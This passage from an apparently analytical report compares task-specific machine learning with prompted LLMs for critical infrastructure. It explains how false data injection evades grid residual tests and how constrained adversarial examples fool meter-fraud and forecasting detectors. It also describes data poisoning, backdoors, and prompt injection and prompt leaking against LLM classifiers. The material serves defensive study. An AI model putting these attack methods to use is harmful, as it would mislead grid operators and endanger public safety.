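# Risks of Pretrained Large Language Models in Critical Infrastructure Compared with Task-Specific Machine Learning

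## Two ways to build a model for critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the systems, such as power, water, transport and communications, whose failure would seriously harm safety, health or the economy. Their operators use machine learning to forecast electricity demand, watch equipment for signs of failure and pick out false readings. The traditional tool is a task-specific model, which engineers train on data gathered for one job. It takes one kind of input, such as a month of meter readings, and gives one kind of output, such as a probability of theft.

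A pretrained large language model (LLM) can do some of the same jobs. Its developer trains it on very large amounts of general text, and other people then apply it to many tasks by writing a prompt, the text given to the model at the time of use. An operator who wants to sort incident reports can write a paragraph of instructions instead of gathering data and training a model. But the operator then relies on a model that somebody else trained, usually on data the operator cannot see, and the instructions enter the model through the same text input as the incoming reports.

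### How a wrong number emptied a reservoir

Infrastructure depends on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. An error in OT can move water, steam or current, while an error in office information technology usually produces a wrong document.

A wrong number did exactly that at Taum Sauk, a hydroelectric plant about 90 miles southwest of St. Louis, with no AI involved. The plant stores energy by pumping water up to a hilltop reservoir and later letting it run back down through turbines. *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006), an expert panel's report for the federal energy regulator, describes how staff in St. Louis decided when to pump and operators at another dam started and stopped the machines remotely. They relied on pressure instruments inside a plastic pipe to measure the level of the upper reservoir. The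 owner, AmerenUE, had lined the reservoir in November 2004 to stop leaks, and the pipe was not firmly anchored to the concrete because bolt holes would have pierced the new liner.

The pipe came loose, and on the morning of 14 December 2005 the pumps kept running after the upper reservoir was full. The reservoir had no spillway, so water poured over the top of the wall, and the rockfill underneath gave way. More than a billion gallons ran out in about 25 minutes. The flood swept away the home of a state park superintendent, whose three children went to hospital, the Southeast Missourian reported.

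The operator on duty was more than 100 miles away and, according to St. Louis Public Radio (2007), testified to not knowing that the level readings were wrong. But staff of the Missouri utility regulator concluded that the company had known about the loose sensors for over two months and that the separate emergency sensors were too high to be of use, according to Water Power Magazine.

Suppose a machine-learning model had replaced the broken instrument and estimated the water level from pump flow. If its estimate had been too low, the pumps would have kept running in the same way. The model could cause this without controlling the pumps, as long as a person or an automatic switch acted on its estimate.

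Wrong data does not always endanger a plant. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, lists a 2008 case at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. A software update on a single computer reset the data on the control system, the safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in cooling water, and the reactor shut down for 48 hours. The shutdown was expensive, but it put the plant in its safe state. The harm from a bad output therefore depends heavily on what the next device or person does with it, which a model's accuracy score does not measure.

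Taum Sauk also left a trail of text. Internal e-mails had warned of trouble before the breach, and the workers' union told reporters that operators had been alerting managers. Reports, logs and messages like these pile up at every large plant, and sorting them is an obvious job for a machine. (It would probably not have saved Taum Sauk, where managers had the warnings and left the sensors unrepaired.)

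### The trained route

Researchers have used both approaches to decide whether a short message from public news reports an incident at a renewable energy facility. For example, "Blades had to be repaired and turbine reported to be noisy" counts as an incident report, while "Truck sends utility pole into restaurant" does not. Wang and Li (2022) trained a classifier for this task. Li, Yang and Sun (2024) prompted LLMs to do it in *Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid*.

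Training a task-specific model begins with data collection. The operator or a contractor gathers past messages. Wang and Li, for example, ended up with 5,190 records. The team can read every record but does not control who wrote them. Anyone who can get an article into the news sources, or who has write access to the file, can add material to the training set. Doing this to change how the model behaves is called data poisoning.

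Annotators then label each record as an incident or a non-incident. These labels define the task, because the model will reproduce whatever distinction the annotators made. A second annotator can relabel a sample and count the disagreements. A careless or bribed annotator can introduce wrong labels, as can anyone else who can edit the label file.

When engineers design a model, they choose how to convert text into numbers and how to reach a decision from those numbers. Wang and Li used BERT and word2vec, two existing language models that convert words into lists of numbers, and fed the result to two kinds of neural network. One detects informative groups of words by scanning a few words at a time, and the other processes the words in order. The operator's own engineers can inspect the code. An outsider's best chance of compromising the model at this stage is through the software libraries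 and ready-made components that the engineers download.

Training then sets the model's internal numbers, its weights, written θ. For each labelled message x with label y, the computer works out a score f(x; θ) between 0 and 1, measures how far the score lies from the label, and adjusts θ to make the total error over all the examples smaller. Afterwards the rule is short:

answer "yes" if f(x; θ) > t, otherwise "no"

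where t is a threshold that the engineers pick. Because the operator holds the data, the code and the settings, it can repeat the training and compare the result. A person with access to the training machine could build in a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input.

The team validates the model on labelled messages kept out of training. Precision is the share of the model's alarms that are genuine, and recall is the share of genuine incidents that it catches. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Wang and Li reached an F1 score of 91.4%. An operator who fears a missed incident more than a false alarm can lower the threshold t, which raises recall but usually reduces precision. Operators can't make this adjustment to a prompted model that answers in words unless its developer exposes the probabilities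 behind the answer. Whoever chooses the test messages, or lets some of them leak into training, can make a poor model look good.

The operator can store the finished classifier as a file and run it on its own hardware, with no outside connection. Its staff can check that the file is the one they tested. An attacker who cannot access the file can still send the classifier messages and look for an adversarial example, an input altered by small, calculated changes so that the model gives the wrong output.

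The remaining steps, monitoring and retraining, continue for as long as the model is in use. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes racing drones that beat the Swiss champion by half a second under a controller trained by trial and error. After a small change to the racetrack, human champions beat the drones easily because the training did not carry over. Safety engineers therefore define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a system is meant to work and for which it has been tested. For the news classifier, this might be short English-language messages about wind and solar sites. A wave of reports about battery fires would fall outside it, and the operator's staff would have to notice, collect new examples and retrain the model. Each retraining also gives an attacker another chance to poison the training data.

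### The prompted route

With an LLM, most of the training takes place years earlier and elsewhere. In pretraining, the developer collects a huge amount of text and trains a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the training sets of leading models at tens of trillions of tokens and the training time at more than 100 days. The developer then trains the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, because a model that has only been pretrained follows instructions poorly.

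The developer's staff do all of this work, and they are nearly the only people who can inspect it. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counts for 2025, 80 were released without their training code and only 4 with open-source training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training set sizes for several of their largest systems. Far more people could tamper with this work, including insiders and contractors at the developer and anyone who publishes text that the developer later collects.

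The operator's part starts with choosing a model. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 45 were available through an API, meaning that the developer runs the model on its own machines and customers send text to it. The next most common arrangement was open weights, which anyone can download and run. Downloading the weights lets an operator freeze the version and keep its messages on site, whereas an operator using an API depends on the developer to keep the same model in service. Neither operator can work out from the weights what the training data contained.

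Someone then writes the system prompt, the part of the prompt that contains the operator's standing instructions. Li and colleagues told the model that its role was to help analyse messages from public news, asked it to judge whether a message mentioned an incident at a renewable energy facility, and told it to answer "yes" or "no" followed by a reason. Writing these instructions was the only development work. The model was as accurate as the trained classifier or better, though the scores seem to come from different sets of messages.

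LLMs have the advantage that any manager can read the system prompt, while nobody can read a task-specific model's parameters, θ. But prose specifies a task loosely. The prompt for Li and colleagues' model first describes the task as concerning incidents at renewable energy facilities, then tells the model to output "yes" for "an incident or illegal activity", without mentioning a facility. This leaves it unclear whether a burglary at a bakery should count. Five thousand labels would have settled many such cases by example, whereas the prompt leaves them to the model.

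People with access to the prompt file can tamper with the instructions directly. Outsiders can try to do it through the messages, because of the way the input is put together. Li and colleagues write the process as

Output = LLM(Input | Prompt)

and what the model actually receives is the system prompt and the message joined end to end. In the trained classifier, x can move the score up or down and has no other effect. In the LLM, the message is text in the same stream as the operator's instructions. Developers mark the two parts differently and train their models to give the operator's part priority, but that priority is a trained habit, and no mechanism in the model enforces it. When a model follows text in its input as an instruction although it should treat that text as data, the failure is a prompt injection.

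Many applications add retrieval, in which software fetches passages from a document store and places them in the prompt so that the model bases its answer on them. The operator's staff choose and maintain the documents and can inspect them. Anyone who can add to the store, including a supplier who emails a manual, can get text into the model's prompt.

The operator may also connect the model to tools that let it, for instance, open a repair order or alert a control room. An LLM whose output can trigger actions as well as produce text is called an agent. The operator's engineers choose which tools it gets and can review each one. A successful injection changes what the agent does as well as what it writes, and anything a tool returns becomes new input that someone may have tampered with. A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can influence it or take information from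 it. Retrieval and tools are optional additions that both increase the attack surface.

The operator's tests come last. Like the validation of a trained classifier, they use labelled messages and produce a score, and the same people can spoil them in the same ways, but they cover less of what the model can do. The news classifier can make only two errors, a yes that should be a no and a no that should be a yes. The LLM also writes a reason, which may be a hallucination (a plausible but false statement) even when the verdict is right. Operators respond with guardrails, which are checks around a model that block or change some of its inputs, outputs or actions. The simplest one here would reject any answer that does not begin with "yes" or "no", which would stop rambling but would not catch a wrong "no".

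All of this affects assurance, the evidence and argument that a system is safe and secure enough for a stated use. When a team trains a task-specific model, much of the evidence comes from records of how they built it. An operator who prompts a pretrained model mostly has to test it from the outside instead, and repeat the tests when the developer changes the model.

Li and colleagues explain the difference in terms of trust. They write that most earlier work on AI for the power grid assumed that trusted staff train the model on data from reliable sources, and that this assumption fails once the weights come from outside. They are right about outside weights, and the point is important, but the assumption was already doubtful for some older models. They cite Wang and Li's classifier as an example of work that makes the assumption, yet it was trained on news articles by strangers and built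 on BERT, which Google had pretrained. Meter readings are not obviously a safe source either, because the meters are in customers' homes and some customers steal electricity.

### Pretraining and prompting are separate changes

The usual comparison between task-specific models and prompted LLMs combines two separate changes. With a prompted LLM, somebody else does the pretraining, and text replaces a fixed procedure as the means of control. An operator can have the first without the second, as with the "trained" classifier, which uses BERT.

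Wang and Li's classifier is an example. Its knowledge of language came from BERT's pretraining, so it could have inherited any flaws in that pretraining. But it has no channel for instructions. If an attacker adds the words "please output no" to a message, the classifier treats them as more text to score, not as an order. They might shift the score, as any odd phrase might, and a patient attacker could search for words that do.

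A pretrained forecasting model belongs in the same category. Its developer trains it on large numbers of time series from many fields, and a grid operator then gives it recent electricity demand and gets a forecast, perhaps without further training. Because its inputs and outputs are numbers, it has no prompt for an attacker to hijack. However, the operator did not choose the training data, and series from retail or web traffic may not help the model forecast demand during a heatwave on the operator's network.

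Fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on a smaller dataset for a particular use, can produce either kind of model. Engineers may replace the last layer of a language model so that it can only return a score, which gives them a classifier much like Wang and Li's. Or they may fine-tune a chat model on plant documents and continue to prompt it in prose. The second model probably handles the plant's vocabulary better than an off-the-shelf LLM does, but it still follows instructions in its input. A safety reviewer therefore learns little from hearing that a model was fine-tuned on a company's own data without also knowing what the model can output and what steers it.

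The remaining combination, a model that an operator pretrains itself and then controls by prompt, hardly exists, and the reason is money.

### What it costs to train a frontier model

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, cost $490 million. Epoch AI multiplied an estimated 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips by a rental price of about $2 an hour. The training used an estimated 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, about as much as 31 average wind turbines produce in a year. The estimate of chip-hours relies largely on vague public statements by xAI, so the true cost could be much higher or lower.

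Training costs have kept rising since. In 2024, Epoch AI found that the cost of training frontier models was growing 2.4 times a year, based on 45 models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts the annual growth at 3.5 times for training costs and 5 times for the computation used. Another year of cost growth at the newer rate would bring a training run like Grok 4's to about $1.7 billion, though this figure is an extrapolation.

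The final training run is also the smaller part of a developer's spending on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the final training of released models took 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024. Even the two Chinese companies, which work behind the frontier and can learn from those ahead of them, spent $216 million and $141 million in a year. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026.

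No water company or grid operator will repeat that work to know what is in its model. An operator might not need a frontier model, though. Stanford HAI notes that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, matches it on several benchmarks thanks to careful selection of training data. A model of that size is far easier to run on the operator's own machines. A specialist laboratory still had to pretrain it, so the operator can choose among suppliers but still depends on one.

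### When the prompted model stops being cheaper

The operator never sees the developer's bill directly. It pays a small charge for every message, and this makes the comparison with a trained model a matter of volume. Let the trained model cost F to build and c per message to run, and let the prompted model cost F′ to set up and p per message. After n messages the totals are F + cn and F′ + pn. They are equal at

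n = (F − F′) / (p − c)

In an illustrative case, F is $60,000, for collecting and labelling a few thousand messages and a few months of an engineer's time, and F′ is $5,000, for writing and trying out a prompt. If p is $0.002 per message and c is $0.00001, then n = 55,000 / 0.00199, or about 27.6 million messages. The prompted model is cheaper below that number.

An operator that sorts 1,000 news items a day would need about 76 years to recover the cost of training a classifier, so cost alone would never justify training one. An operator that screens a million log entries a day would recover it in four weeks, and the same company may well do both jobs.

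The break-even point is sensitive to p, which is hard to estimate. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, estimates that mid-tier models offer 90% of the capability of flagship models at one-sixth of the cost. If $0.002 is the mid-tier price, a flagship model costs $0.012 per message and the break-even point drops to 4.6 million messages. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. His benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, so the rate for sorting messages may differ, but one 13-fold fall would raise the break-even point to around 382 million messages.

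The operator gets much of the saving in that second figure only by switching to a newer, cheaper model, which the operator has not yet tested. This hardly matters for a shop's chatbot, but in a plant where the assurance case names a particular model, the operator has to revisit the case with every switch.

So assurance belongs in the formula. Call its cost A for the trained model and A′ for the prompted one:

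n = (F + A − F′ − A′) / (p − c)

Suppose A is $20,000 and A′ is $50,000. A′ is higher because the operator of the prompted model has no training records to examine and must also test for prompt injection. The fixed costs become $80,000 and $55,000 respectively. Now suppose the developer withdraws the prompted model and the operator must repeat half of the tests on its successor.

| Illustrative case | Gap in fixed costs | Gap per message | Break-even (messages) |
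|---|---|---|---|
| No assurance costs | $55,000 | $0.00199 | 27.6 million |
| Assurance of $20,000 (trained) and $50,000 (prompted) | $25,000 | $0.00199 | 12.6 million |
| The same, plus one $25,000 retest of the prompted model | $0 | $0.00199 | 0 |

In the last row, the prompted model has no upfront cost advantage left and is more expensive from the first message. This conclusion depends on the guess that A′ exceeds A, which is debatable. Trained models need retraining, and each retrained version needs validation too. If that costs $25,000 over the same period, the cost gap returns to its original size. The developer of a pretrained model could also test it once and share the evidence with hundreds of customers, which the builder of a one-off classifier can't do, although evidence about a model in general does not cover one operator's prompt, documents and tools. If a regulator asks for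 the same evidence on both routes and it costs the same to produce, A and A′ cancel and the first row still holds.

The formula still leaves out the cost of mistakes, which in infrastructure can be much larger than the other costs. Suppose one model misses one more incident per million messages than the other, and a missed incident costs $10,000 on average. The extra misses then add one cent to the cost of every message, five times the price p in the example. To choose the cheaper model, an operator needs to know both error rates to within a few parts per million, for messages an attacker might send as well as for ordinary ones.

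## Trained detectors for false meter data and electricity theft

A model's error rate on ordinary inputs does not reliably predict its error rate on inputs an attacker has chosen. Since 2018, researchers have measured both rates for task-specific models in power grids, and the rate on attacker-chosen inputs is often much higher. Much of this work studies models that detect false grid meter readings or electricity theft by customers.

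### State estimation and the residual test

A control centre cannot measure everything it needs to know about a grid. Its software works out the rest from the available meters, a calculation called state estimation, and operators use the result to decide, for example, whether to raise a generator's output in case another one fails. In the simplest version,

z = Hx + e

where z is the list of m meter readings, x is the list of n unknown quantities (usually voltage angles at the grid's junctions), and e is measurement error. H is a table of numbers that follows from the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. There are normally more meters than unknowns, so the readings overlap, and the software picks the estimate x̂ that fits them best.

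The overlap also helps detect broken meters. A broken meter's readings will usually be inconsistent with those of its neighbours, and then no estimate fits all the readings well. The software therefore computes the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, which is the overall gap between the actual readings and those the estimate implies. It raises an alarm if the residual exceeds a threshold τ.

On a line that splits in two, meter 1 measures the current before the split, and meters 2 and 3 measure the branches. By Kirchhoff's law, the first reading must equal the sum of the other two, say 100, 60 and 40 amps. If an attacker lowers only meter 2, to 50, the best fit is 53.3 and 43.3 amps in the branches, with a residual of 5.8 amps. If the meters are accurate to within an amp, that residual sets off the alarm. But if the attacker also lowers meter 1 to 90, the three readings are consistent with branch currents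 of 50 and 40 amps, so the residual is zero even though the estimate for meter 2's branch is 10 amps too low.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this works in any grid that the equation describes. Suppose the attacker adds a list of errors a to the readings and chooses a = Hc, for any list c. The best-fit estimate then moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

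‖(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖

which is the old residual. If the honest readings passed the test, the false ones pass too. (In the example, c is (−10, 0) and a is (−10, −10, 0).) The attacker chooses c, and c is exactly the error in the operator's picture of the grid. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, ten compromised meters were usually enough to put a chosen error into one chosen quantity.

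The attack is still hard to carry out. The attacker has to know H, which power companies normally keep in their control centres and which changes with every planned repair or unexpected outage. Many of the meters are inside protected substations. The proof also relies on a linear approximation that becomes less accurate in large grids. Liu, Ning and Reiter add that an experienced operator might notice something odd.

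### Why researchers turned to neural networks

Changing the threshold cannot fix the residual test, because the false readings leave the residual unchanged. An operator can protect the meters better or install additional, more secure ones, but both cost money. A neural network trained on past readings needs no new equipment, and it can learn that some combinations of readings rarely occur even though they are physically possible.

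*SearchFromFree* (Li, Yang and Sun, 2020) cites an estimate that thieves take up to $6 billion of electricity a year in the United States. A utility can look for theft by installing more sensors or by training a model on the half-hourly readings that smart meters already send.

Grid companies use machine learning. The review *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) mentions decision trees that assess the security of the European transmission system and of Entergy's grid in New Orleans. But the neural detectors discussed here are research systems that their authors trained and attacked on simulated grids, a test plant or archived data.

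### Adversarial examples that obey the physics

Let f be a trained model, x an input, y the correct answer and L a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. To make an adversarial example, the attacker looks for a change δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ε limits the size of the change so that nobody notices it. Chen, Tan and Deka (2018), in *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?*, point out that this is training in reverse. Training holds the data still and adjusts the model's weights to make L smaller, while the attacker holds the weights still and adjusts the data to make L larger. Both can follow the gradient, which gives the direction in which L changes fastest.

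An attacker who alters a photograph can change any pixel independently, but grid readings have to stay consistent with each other. Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *ConAML*, therefore add two conditions:

δᵢ = 0 for every meter i that the attacker does not control, and Φδ = 0 for the rest

where Φ is a table of the physical relations among the compromised meters. For the three meters above, Φ is (1, −1, −1), so the change at meter 1 must equal the changes at meters 2 and 3 combined.

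Suppose the gradient gives changes of −1 amp for meter 1, +3 for meter 2 and +1 for meter 3. Together these would break Kirchhoff's law, and the residual test might catch them. The *ConAML* algorithm keeps the changes to meters 2 and 3 and calculates the change to meter 1 from them, which is +4 amps. Raising meter 1 reduces L, but the step as a whole still increases it. The physical constraint makes the search less efficient, but the algorithm can repeat such steps until the model gives the wrong answer.

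An electricity thief has a different problem. Nobody will compare the false readings with the true ones, so they don't need to be close. The thief wants the smallest bill that the detector accepts. For a day of readings a₁ to a₄₈, *SearchFromFree* writes this as

minimise a₁ + … + a₄₈ subject to f(a) = "normal" and every aᵢ ≥ 0

### The experiments of 2018 to 2020

Chen and colleagues attacked two models without using their weights. They trained a substitute model, made adversarial examples against it and fed these to the target models. This often works because models trained on similar data tend to share weaknesses.

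Their first target sorted voltage signals into normal ones and three kinds of disturbance, with 97.5% accuracy. When they made small changes to 40% of the points in each signal, accuracy fell to 67.5%, though the paper's introduction gives a much higher error rate, with over 70% of the altered signals misclassified. The second target forecast the energy use of a simulated 12-storey office building in Seattle from data such as temperature settings and occupancy. Its average error rose from 5.29% on clean data to 25.90% when the attack shifted the temperature settings by 0.35% and the occupancy figures by 2.44% on average, and to 55.37% under a stronger attack.

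*ConAML* tested a more realistic attacker, who could read and change only some of the meters, could not see the target model and had to finish before the next reading. In a simulated grid with 46 line measurements, the operator's network classified 98.3% of genuine and false readings correctly. When the attacker compromised 10, 13 and 15 meters, the network detected only 14.4%, 4.3% and 28.1% of the false readings, respectively. Each attack took about a fifth of a second or less, while grid control systems typically collect readings every two to four seconds.

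In that experiment, an earlier attack method that used a neural network to imitate normal readings evaded the detector every time. However, more than 90% of its readings broke the physical rules, so the old residual test would have removed them. An operator who installs a neural detector should therefore keep the residual test running.

The same method worked on data from a small working water treatment plant, where the constraints are inequalities (for example, the flow at one meter cannot exceed the flow at a meter upstream). A detector with 97.2% accuracy caught 1.1% to 2.3% of the false flow readings. Surprisingly, when attackers with seven compromised meters could see every reading but not the model, the detector caught 89.3% of their attempts. Their search probably stopped at the first change that fooled the substitute model, whereas attackers with a partial view had to find changes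 that worked for many possible values of the hidden readings.

*SearchFromFree* is an earlier paper by Li, Yang and Sun, who ran the study of prompted models described above. They used meter data from more than 5,000 Irish customers but had no records of real theft, so they altered half of the daily records in six ways, such as multiplying the readings by a constant or reporting zero for part of the day. They trained three types of network, and the best reached 97.5% accuracy. Their attack starts with readings near zero and raises them until a substitute model accepts them.

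| Operator's network | Accuracy before the attack | Share of attacks detected | Electricity reported per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 86.9% | 0% | 0.75 kWh |
| Convolutional | 93.5% | 31% | 1.59 kWh |
| Recurrent | 97.5% | 21% | 0.28 kWh |

An average honest customer in the data used 32.05 kWh a day, so the thief would pay for at most 5% of normal consumption. A cruder thief who scaled down the true readings had to report over 20 kWh to have a good chance of evading detection.

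These figures are alarming, but it is easy to read too much into them. A one-line rule that flagged every home reporting less than 2 kWh a day would catch most of these attacks, though it would also flag some empty houses. A thief could avoid the rule by reporting more use, but would then steal less. The best network also wrongly flagged 2.58% of honest daily records, which would mean about 26,000 false alarms a day for a utility with a million customers.

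### Attacks that learn the grid from its own data

In 2011 an attacker needed to know H, the matrix that relates the grid's state to its meter readings. More recently, attackers have instead trained a generative network on old readings to learn how the quantities vary together. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) notes that such attacks now work on test systems with up to 118 junctions.

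*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026), published in November, describes one of the newest attacks. The attack changes only the compromised channels and uses the full nonlinear equations, rather than the linear approximation, to measure its effect. It evaded ten machine-learning detectors 84.28% of the time on average and the standard residual test 83.45% of the time. If both figures cover the same attacks, at least two-thirds of the attacks evaded both a typical detector and the residual test. The attack made the operator's estimate of how demand was spread across the grid wrong by 22.31% on average.

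These attacks may be flawed because their false readings can fit the equations too well. Real meters are noisy, so genuine readings never fit perfectly, but a generative network tends to smooth out the noise. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) observe in *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* that the usual test flags only large residuals, so it misses suspiciously small ones. In a grid with 100 more meters than unknowns, for example, the squared residual (scaled by the expected noise) should be about 100, give or take 14. A value of 60 would easily pass the usual test, although genuine readings would rarely produce it.

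They prove that, under certain conditions, the expected residuals of normal and attacked readings differ. This defence needs no neural network, but it would not catch the original attack, because a = Hc leaves the normal measurement noise in place. An attacker who knew about the check could also presumably add some noise back.

### A changing grid and poisoned records

The gap also stays the same when the layout of the grid changes. This matters because, according to Liu, Wu and Liu, detectors that learn from data become less effective after such a change unless the operator retrains them. The change is an example of drift, where the conditions a model is used in come to differ from those in its training data. It can happen without an attacker, for example when a crew takes a line out of service for maintenance.

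Drift also hurts attackers, because a copy of H or a file of old readings goes out of date too. But the operator has to keep the detector accurate all the time, while an attacker can wait for a day when grid conditions are close to those in the stolen data.

Retraining also brings back the risk of data poisoning, which in a grid can start at the meters themselves. Zhang, Liu and colleagues write the attacker's task as two nested problems. The operator chooses the weights θ* that best fit the clean and poisoned records together, and the attacker chooses the poisoned records so that θ* does as badly as possible on later data:

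maximise L(test data, θ*) over the poisoned records, where θ* minimises the training error on clean + poisoned records

Electricity thieves can corrupt a detector's training data without any skill if they are already stealing when the data is collected. *SearchFromFree* assumed that all the original Irish customers were honest, which was reasonable because they had volunteered for a study. A utility that assumed the same of its ordinary customers would label existing thieves as normal, and the detector would learn to classify their consumption that way. The utility can at least investigate a sample of those customers, because it has the records and knows where they came from.

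### What the attacker needs and what limits the damage

All of these attacks require access to meters, which is easy for a thief, who has one at home, but much harder for someone who wants to mislead a control centre. The attacker must also know the target model or have data good enough to train a substitute. The published results are probably too favourable to attackers on this point, because the attacker's and the defender's training data came from the same simulator or archive. In *SearchFromFree*, some of the same records appeared in both sets. The calculation is easy by comparison, and an ordinary desktop computer with a graphics card was enough for the theft attack.

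These detectors, like the news classifier, give one of two answers and have no channel for prompt injection, so a successful attacker can only change the answer. If the detector supplements the residual test, fooling it leaves the operator no worse off than before it was installed, provided nobody has relaxed the other checks because of it. But a false "normal" can still do serious harm, as the wrong water level reading did at Taum Sauk.

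### The same attacks on pretrained forecasters

Forecasting allows a fairer comparison because both kinds of model can take the same numbers as input and produce the same kind of output. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) ran the same attack on both. The attack doesn't require access to a model's weights. The attacker adds a small random signal to the input, checks whether the forecast moves towards a meaningless target, and uses the result to decide which way to push each reading. They limited the changes to 2% of the dataset's average value.

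The targets included GPT-4, which received the readings as text, and Time-LLM, which converts readings into a form that an existing language model (here GPT-2) can process. They also included TimeGPT, which, despite its name, was trained on a large collection of time series rather than text. The researchers trained the task-specific models, iTransformer and TimesNet, on each dataset. The table gives the rise in average error under attack, calculated from the researchers' results.

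| Model | Electricity transformers, set 1 | Electricity transformers, set 2 | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, readings as text | 15% | 22% | 27% |
| Time-LLM | 23% | 22% | 53% |
| TimeGPT | 3% | 5% | 65% |
| iTransformer (task-specific) | 4% | 4% | 23% |
| TimesNet (task-specific) | 5% | 2% | 7% |

Liu, Jiang and colleagues conclude that LLM-based forecasters are generally less robust than task-specific ones. The electricity results support this for models that began as language models, but TimeGPT is about as robust there as the two task-specific models. It does worst on weather, which grid forecasters also need to predict. Pretraining on numbers therefore seems to help in some settings but not others. The evidence is limited because it covers only one attack and two task-specific models, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

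Vulnerability to attack may depend more on which pretrained model is used than on whether the model is pretrained or trained for the task. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six pretrained forecasters but did not test a task-specific model for comparison. On electricity data, an attacker with the model's weights increased the error of Google's TimesFM by about 27 times its normal level, while the errors of three others rose by 18% to 31%. When the attacker lacked the weights, the increases ranged from zero for UniTS to 145% for TimesFM. Giving the models more history improved their ordinary forecasts but also gave the attacker more readings to change. In one test, lengthening the input from 128 to 512 readings raised the error under attack more than sevenfold.

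An attacker also does not need to build a substitute for a pretrained forecaster. A utility's own model sits on the utility's computers, but anyone can download TimesFM or pay for TimeGPT. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, bought 10,000 TimeGPT queries a month for $99. On electricity demand in northern Illinois, their attack that did not use the model's weights raised TimesFM's average error from 0.257 to 0.425, and the strongest attack that used them raised it to 0.665.

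They also found a defence that a model with a fixed input size cannot use. TimesFM and TimeGPT accept histories of any length, so the operator can split the readings into shorter series, for instance by taking every second one, and compare the forecasts. Unaltered data gives similar forecasts, but adversarial changes depend on the whole series, so the forecasts differ when some of it is missing. In the main tests, the check missed between 0% and 8.7% of attacks and wrongly rejected between 0% and 7.2% of unaltered inputs, depending on the model and data. It also caught 99% of attacks that altered only 40% of the readings. But that attack was not designed to keep the shorter series' forecasts consistent, which an attacker who knew about the defence would try to do.

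## Prompted models in a smart-grid security study

The attacks on forecasters changed numbers by small, calculated amounts. An LLM that reads messages is also open to a simpler attack, in which somebody adds a sentence telling it what to answer. Li and colleagues tried this in the 2024 study (revised in 2025) that includes the prompted news classifier.

The smart-grid study included two experiments. In one, an outsider made five LLMs misclassify news messages. In the other, a user made the same five models reveal data that the operator had told them to withhold. The survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) uses Perez and Ribeiro's names for these two aims, goal hijacking and prompt leaking.

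### Which threats the study covers

Li and colleagues start from the trust argument described earlier, that a power company's staff cannot vouch for a model whose weights came from outside. They add that such a model may behave unexpectedly when an attacker words the input carefully.

The experiments do not really test this argument, because nobody tampered with the weights or training data of the five models. Even if a power company managed to train its own instruction-following LLM on text it had checked, an attacker could probably mislead that model just as easily, because the weakness comes from the way prompts work. Using another developer's weights mainly affects how the company can fix the weakness. It can fine-tune the model if the weights are open, but otherwise it has to wait for the developer to fix it.

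The study deliberately leaves out several threats. It excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its developer has forbidden, because they affect every LLM application. It also excludes the risk that an LLM provider trains on a customer's inputs, on the assumption that a grid operator would use a private or regulated cloud. It leaves employees' unauthorised use of public chatbots for the firewall to block. These exclusions are sensible in a short paper, but the reason for leaving out jailbreaks would also rule out prompt injection, which affects every LLM application too.

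An earlier list was broader. Ruan, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Applying Large Language Models to Power Systems*, described four kinds of threat without running any experiments:

- **Privacy invasion.** An attacker questions a widely accessible assistant until it reveals operating data, control strategies or security procedures.
- **Deteriorated performance.** An attacker corrupts the data used for training or fine-tuning, or changes the weights of the deployed model.
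- **Semantic divergence.** An attacker alters an operator's question or the model's answer on the way. A question about "real-time load" might become one about "historical load", so that the operator gets a correct answer to the wrong question.
- **Denial of service.** An attacker floods the model with queries, or sends a few that are long and complex enough to tie it up.

Much of this list also applies to older software. Attackers can poison a trained detector, and anyone who can rewrite messages between an operator and an ordinary database can cause semantic divergence. Denial of service differs more, because an LLM's workload grows with the amount it reads and writes, so a single query can require a lot of computation. The news classifier does roughly the same small calculation for every short message.

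### One sentence added to 423 messages

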